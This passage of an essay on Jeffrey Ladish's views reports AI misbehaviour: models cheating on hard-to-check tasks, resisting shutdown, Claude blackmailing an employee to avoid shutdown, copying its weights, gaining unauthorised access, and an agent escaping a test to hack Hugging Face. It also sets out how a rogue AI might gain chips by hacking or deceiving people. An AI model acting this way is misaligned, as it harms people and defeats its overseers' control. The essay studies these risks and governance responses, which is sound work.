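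The study also does not show that any model would try this unprompted. Ladish called it "entirely a capability test". Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts even as models' measured ability at such tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, but this was after it was trained on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. People who deliberately release self-copying models may be the more immediate danger, since anyone can download the Qwen models.

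In Ladish's account of how a rogue AI might survive, an agent with long-term aims would have a reason to acquire as many chips as it could, because it runs on them. It might do so lawfully, by earning money for a company that then buys more. An impatient agent, or one that expected its developer to shut it down, might get them by hacking instead. Ladish pointed out, in reply to people reassured by the scarcity of suitable machines, that there are still millions and that an agent could look for the people who have access to them. It could trick those people even if defenders had better technology. He wants cloud companies to watch for this and to know who their customers are, which would also help against human hackers.

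A rogue copy of a leading model would also have to get its own weights past the developer's defences, and might need specialised hardware to run. Air and colleagues expect these obstacles to shrink as smaller models improve. Shutdown resistance is only a nuisance while a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can cut the power. A model that had already replicated onto other people's machines would be much harder to stop, because no single switch would turn off every copy.

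### Ladish's assessment of alignment in May 2026

Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that current models do not seem to scheme over the long term and have not yet developed a survival drive, which he called "great news". He uses them every day and enjoys it. He compared them to well-trained dogs that may still jump on the table and eat the food when their owner leaves the room.

AI models cheat most when a task is difficult and the result is hard to check. Ladish cited a recent report by METR, which evaluates AI models. By his account, the evaluators spent most of their effort trying to stop models from cheating or working out how well the models had really done. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this, since customers don't want faked work. But Ladish worries that companies will fix it last on the questions that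 matter most, such as humanity's long-term future, because those are the hardest to check. He would count it as real progress if models stopped cheating on hard-to-check work.

Labenz asked whether developers might be able to train models to want to be good, and then keep them that way. Ladish had "very little" hope of it. He was impressed by Claude's moral advice and thought a person who gave it would seem very good, but that a person who lied as often as Claude does would seem very bad. These traits rarely occur together in people but do in models, so he thinks good advice is weak evidence of a model's motives. He grew up in a religious home with many rules and became skilled at looking like "a very good Christian boy" while doing as he liked when nobody was watching. He expects training that rewards good behaviour to produce the same result in models.

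Ladish therefore bases his hopes for alignment on interpretability and on controlled experiments that train models in different ways and compare the results. He gave the example of blackmail in an Anthropic experiment, where Claude models threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Ladish had complained that nobody knew exactly why, and he was delighted when Anthropic traced much of the behaviour to its source in training.

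### The case for optimism

That work also gives the best reason to doubt his pessimism. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so a model acting as an agent in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Blackmail, at least, did not seem to come from the pressure to finish tasks that Ladish blames for shutdown resistance. He makes a similar distinction himself, attributing the blackmail to the character the model was playing.

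The researchers first trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations, which cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3 per cent. They then trained on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. With enough data, the first kind of training had reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, and the advice conversations matched that with about a twenty-eighth as much data. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

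Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to say good things to users, and it then behaved better when it had to act for itself. A model's moral talk and its behaviour seem to be more closely connected than Ladish allows, at least after the right training. But their tests used fictional dilemmas in which the wrong choice was easy to recognise. They don't show that a model will be honest about a long piece of work that nobody can properly check, which is Ladish's main concern.

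Others at Anthropic have mixed views. The Anthropic post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also seen some poor generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models did. The best methods in the May paper may generalise well but not be typical of alignment training as a whole.

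In the months after Ladish's interview, problems also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Lindsey mentions AI systems trying to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents are more serious than cheating on a programming task, though they don't by themselves show that any model has the lasting goals Ladish fears.

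Lindsey's note also complicates Ladish's hope for interpretability. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but has shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating incidents and detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down. The need for this work is growing because newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning. In May Ladish could point to models that wrote down their plans to cheat, but such evidence may become harder to find.

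## Timelines and the call for a halt, 2024 to 2026

The research that Ladish hopes will make AI safe could take many years. Whether there is enough time depends on how soon AI becomes too capable to control.

### Timelines

In April 2024 Ladish told Filan that AGI might be ten years away or only two. He argued that even a 10 per cent chance of two years would justify "pretty drastic actions" to avoid stumbling into systems people couldn't control. Two years later, by his own account, models still struggled with long tasks. That hardly counts against him, since an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. But his argument also depends on the premise that AGI built so soon would probably be uncontrollable, and someone who doubts this has much less reason to act drastically.

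By early 2025 Ladish sounded surer. In an interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, reposted as Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, he said developers were "very close" to AI that could do everything a human can do, including hacking, deception and long-term planning. His main evidence was reinforcement learning. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had beaten 11 per cent of human programmers on a competition site. After roughly a week of training with this method, its successor R1 beat at least 94 per cent. He also relied on informal conversations with friends at the leading companies, who were scared, saw no sign of progress stopping, and thought AI might soon do all of their research. A company with a few hundred top researchers could then have the equivalent of thousands, or possibly millions.

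The DeepSeek result shows how fast a model can improve at problems whose answers a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about work that lasts for months, where it takes a long time to find out which decisions were good. Ladish agreed that such work is harder to train for. But he pointed out that generals and business leaders plan for decades without having practised on decades-long tasks, and he saw no reason why AI couldn't learn from shorter tasks in the same way.

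In May 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was very uncertain how smart models could get and how fast. He thought it was "probably game over pretty fast" if AI systems improved themselves quickly. If progress stayed gradual, he expected people to keep an advantage in strategy and coordination for a while and to be able to use their own AI agents to defend their computers. On 9 June, in a post that Palisade Research shared, he wrote that he had talked to Australia's ABC about whether people can control AI agents and about the risk of human extinction. He gave no date for AGI in the post.

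His forecasts about hacking are easier to check. In the May 2026 interview, Ladish said his team had briefed Congress on autonomous hacking agents about a year and a half earlier, which would be late 2024. In September 2025 Palisade Research reported that o3 had broken into a simulated company network on its own, moving through three machines to reach the most protected server. Two months later it reported that GPT-5 had beaten 93 per cent of the humans in one of the year's hardest hacking contests.

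In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from confinement during a security test, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The next month OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models (Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI). Ladish's warning to Congress more than a year earlier was right.

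He had also guessed in early 2025 that AI would be able to fully replicate itself in one to two years. AI did this in Palisade's own study a little over a year later, though only by attacking servers with simple flaws.

### Red lines and an emergency brake

In 2024 Ladish summed up the existing rules for AI as "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." He wanted the government to make the leading developers work in very secure environments and report in detail on their work, more like a nuclear weapons project than a tech company. He also wanted a way to stop development when AI reached a red line, a capability specified in advance.

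Ladish didn't claim to know where all the red lines should be. He proposed that the best experts meet to debate where to set them and explain their choices to the public. He named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Yann LeCun, who thinks warnings of extinction are wrong and whom Ladish said he didn't like. Ladish would have told such a panel that developers had already reached the point where they should work very differently.

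Ladish's clearest red line was AI that builds a successor more than twice as good without human help. Such a system could improve extremely quickly, because its successor could do the same. He wanted developers to stop before reaching that point, secure their systems and make a plan. He didn't say how to measure "twice as good", which matters because a model can double its score on one test and barely improve on another.

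He also wanted tests of how well developers understand their models, because a model that was plotting against them might still behave well in every other test. He credited the idea to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Interpretability researchers told Ladish that their tools were too weak even to define what understanding a model would mean, but they were sure they didn't understand current models. He asked them to use that judgment to write a rough test, with questions that anyone who understood a model could answer. The test could show that a developer didn't understand its model, but not that it did. Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, such a test would help in deciding when to lift a halt.

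By early 2025 Ladish wanted a moratorium on particular kinds of AI. He told Docker that nobody should build systems far better than people at strategic hacking, persuasion or commanding a battle until researchers understood them well enough to proceed safely. A system that was superhuman only at chemistry might be acceptable with enough care. If the dangerous kinds were still far off, he said, nobody would lose anything by promising not to build them.

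That is true only if the ban stays narrow. Ladish said that the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as planning far ahead and working without direction, are the same ones that would let it replace workers. He saw this as another reason for limits, since they would protect jobs too. But it also means companies would lose something they badly want well before anyone built a forbidden system.

By then he saw security as a way to buy time. If developers keep making AI more capable, he said, they will end up like "six-year-olds trying to secure against professional hackers". A model might even escape by making a deal with a foreign spy inside the company. In 2022 he had hoped that good security would give a careful developer time to make a dangerous system safe. He now thought that no security would contain a system much better at hacking than the people guarding it, so somebody had to stop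 developers from building one.

David Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, supports red lines only if they are enforced, so that developers can't ignore them. He compares the current approach to officials moving a reservoir's "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down whenever the water gets too low. Ladish had asked for compulsory rules, so he and Manheim largely agree, but the means to slow AI development still don't exist. In August 2026, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, was still discussing proposals to build the "pedals and sensing systems" that would make it easier to slow down in a crisis.

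### How close AI is to the red line

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The warning implies that its models could not yet do so, but that the company expected something close to Ladish's red line before long. Independent forecasts from 2025 were more cautious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Anthropic knows its own models better than outsiders do, but its warning does not measure what they can do, and neither source shows how much better a successor built without people would be.

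Crossing the red line also might not lead to superintelligence. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce it. In early 2025 Ladish told Docker that models trained on code and maths had not yet transferred much of that skill to other work, though he expected them to. He added that AI that was superhuman only at hacking, programming and trading could still be extremely dangerous, and might design successors that learned the skills it lacked. If Reed is right, a halt at Ladish's red line would come too early and delay useful technology, but waiting for proof could leave no time to stop if Reed is wrong. Ladish would accept the delay, for much the same reason that he thought a 10 per cent chance of early AGI was enough to act on.

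### The agreement Ladish wants

At the end of the May 2026 interview, Labenz asked Ladish which solutions looked most promising. Ladish favoured exploring many technical ideas but kept returning to computing power. He expects most of the intelligence on Earth to run in data centres full of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to know where each other's chips are and roughly what they are used for. The two governments could then agree not to start full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI development entirely and build ever better successors. The halt would give interpretability researchers time to learn what motivates these systems.

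Labenz described an agreement as the only strategy Ladish really believes will work. Ladish himself put it slightly less strongly, saying that "most of my hope" lay in an agreement and that with one "we have a good shot".

He would let companies go on making products and medicines with AI. The halt would last until researchers understood AI systems' motives well enough to trust them with AI development, which he thought might take five or ten years. He didn't say who would decide when they had succeeded, what would happen to a country that cheated, or how much AI-led research would be legal in the meantime. The last omission is serious because, if the agreement forbids only handing over development "entirely", a company could keep a few people to approve what its AI systems propose and still claim to comply.

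The idea soon had support inside the industry. Anthropic's June warning, a blog post by Clark and Marina Favaro, called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several executives had endorsed slowing down for safety reasons by September. This fits what Ladish had heard from friends at the companies, who would rather not race but expected somebody else to if they stopped. An agreement would remove that excuse, but executives who endorse one can keep racing until it is in place.

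### Enforcement and objections

Ladish called the monitoring "technically quite feasible" and said the politics would be harder. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, gives an idea of what would be involved. The treaty, by Scher and colleagues, goes further than anything Ladish described.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
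|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI | Forbidden, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses |

DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows, so the draft would forbid training another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 243 times as many.

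To find hidden chips, governments would use supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, so inspectors would need physical access to data centres. Ladish hopes for monitoring that requires little trust, but for now American and Chinese inspectors would have to work inside each other's data centres.

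His own proposal might be even harder to verify. A huge training run needs thousands of chips for a long time, whereas AI systems doing AI research may look much like AI systems writing ordinary software. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. If Anthropic's June warning is right, that stage may not be far off.

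Rivals might also defect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose bringing in other countries, sanctioning those that refuse, and taking stronger measures if sanctions fail. Ladish responds that neither Americans nor Chinese want to lose control of their AI. This gives both governments a reason to sign, but a government that thinks it can control a more powerful system still has a reason to cheat. Ladish also warned that one country's AI agents might secretly take over the other's computers, and neither side could be sure it hadn't happened, which makes trust harder.

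A halt would also delay benefits, as Scher and colleagues admit. Ladish replies that people can do a great deal with AI short of superintelligence. A slower plan can still allow rapid change. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, it still expects only 8 per cent of Americans to be in paid work by the mid-2030s, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports. The main loss would be discoveries that only a much more capable system could make, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

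Instead of calling a halt, governments could build defences and make society more resilient, which is how they manage most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues think this is worth doing but not enough. Even where defence can eventually win, as it may in computer security, AI may be able to attack important systems before anyone has finished protecting them.

Resilience would help in Ladish's gradual scenario, where people can still out-strategise AI and have time to strengthen their defences. It would help much less if AI came to outplan people within months. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence. Governments can start building resilience without a treaty, so starting makes sense whoever is right about the speed of AI progress. Resilience can substitute for a halt only if progress stays slow enough for people to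 adapt, and Ladish doesn't claim to know whether it will.

Ladish thinks politics and messaging are the biggest obstacle. Palisade's demonstrations have reached politicians, and Representative Scott Perry cited them in a House hearing, according to Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*. But Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness between countries, and working up to the full agreement. Ladish's plan could begin the same way, since he wants the two governments to know about each other's chips before they make a deal. The halt he wants would also require them to agree on which kinds of AI research to forbid.
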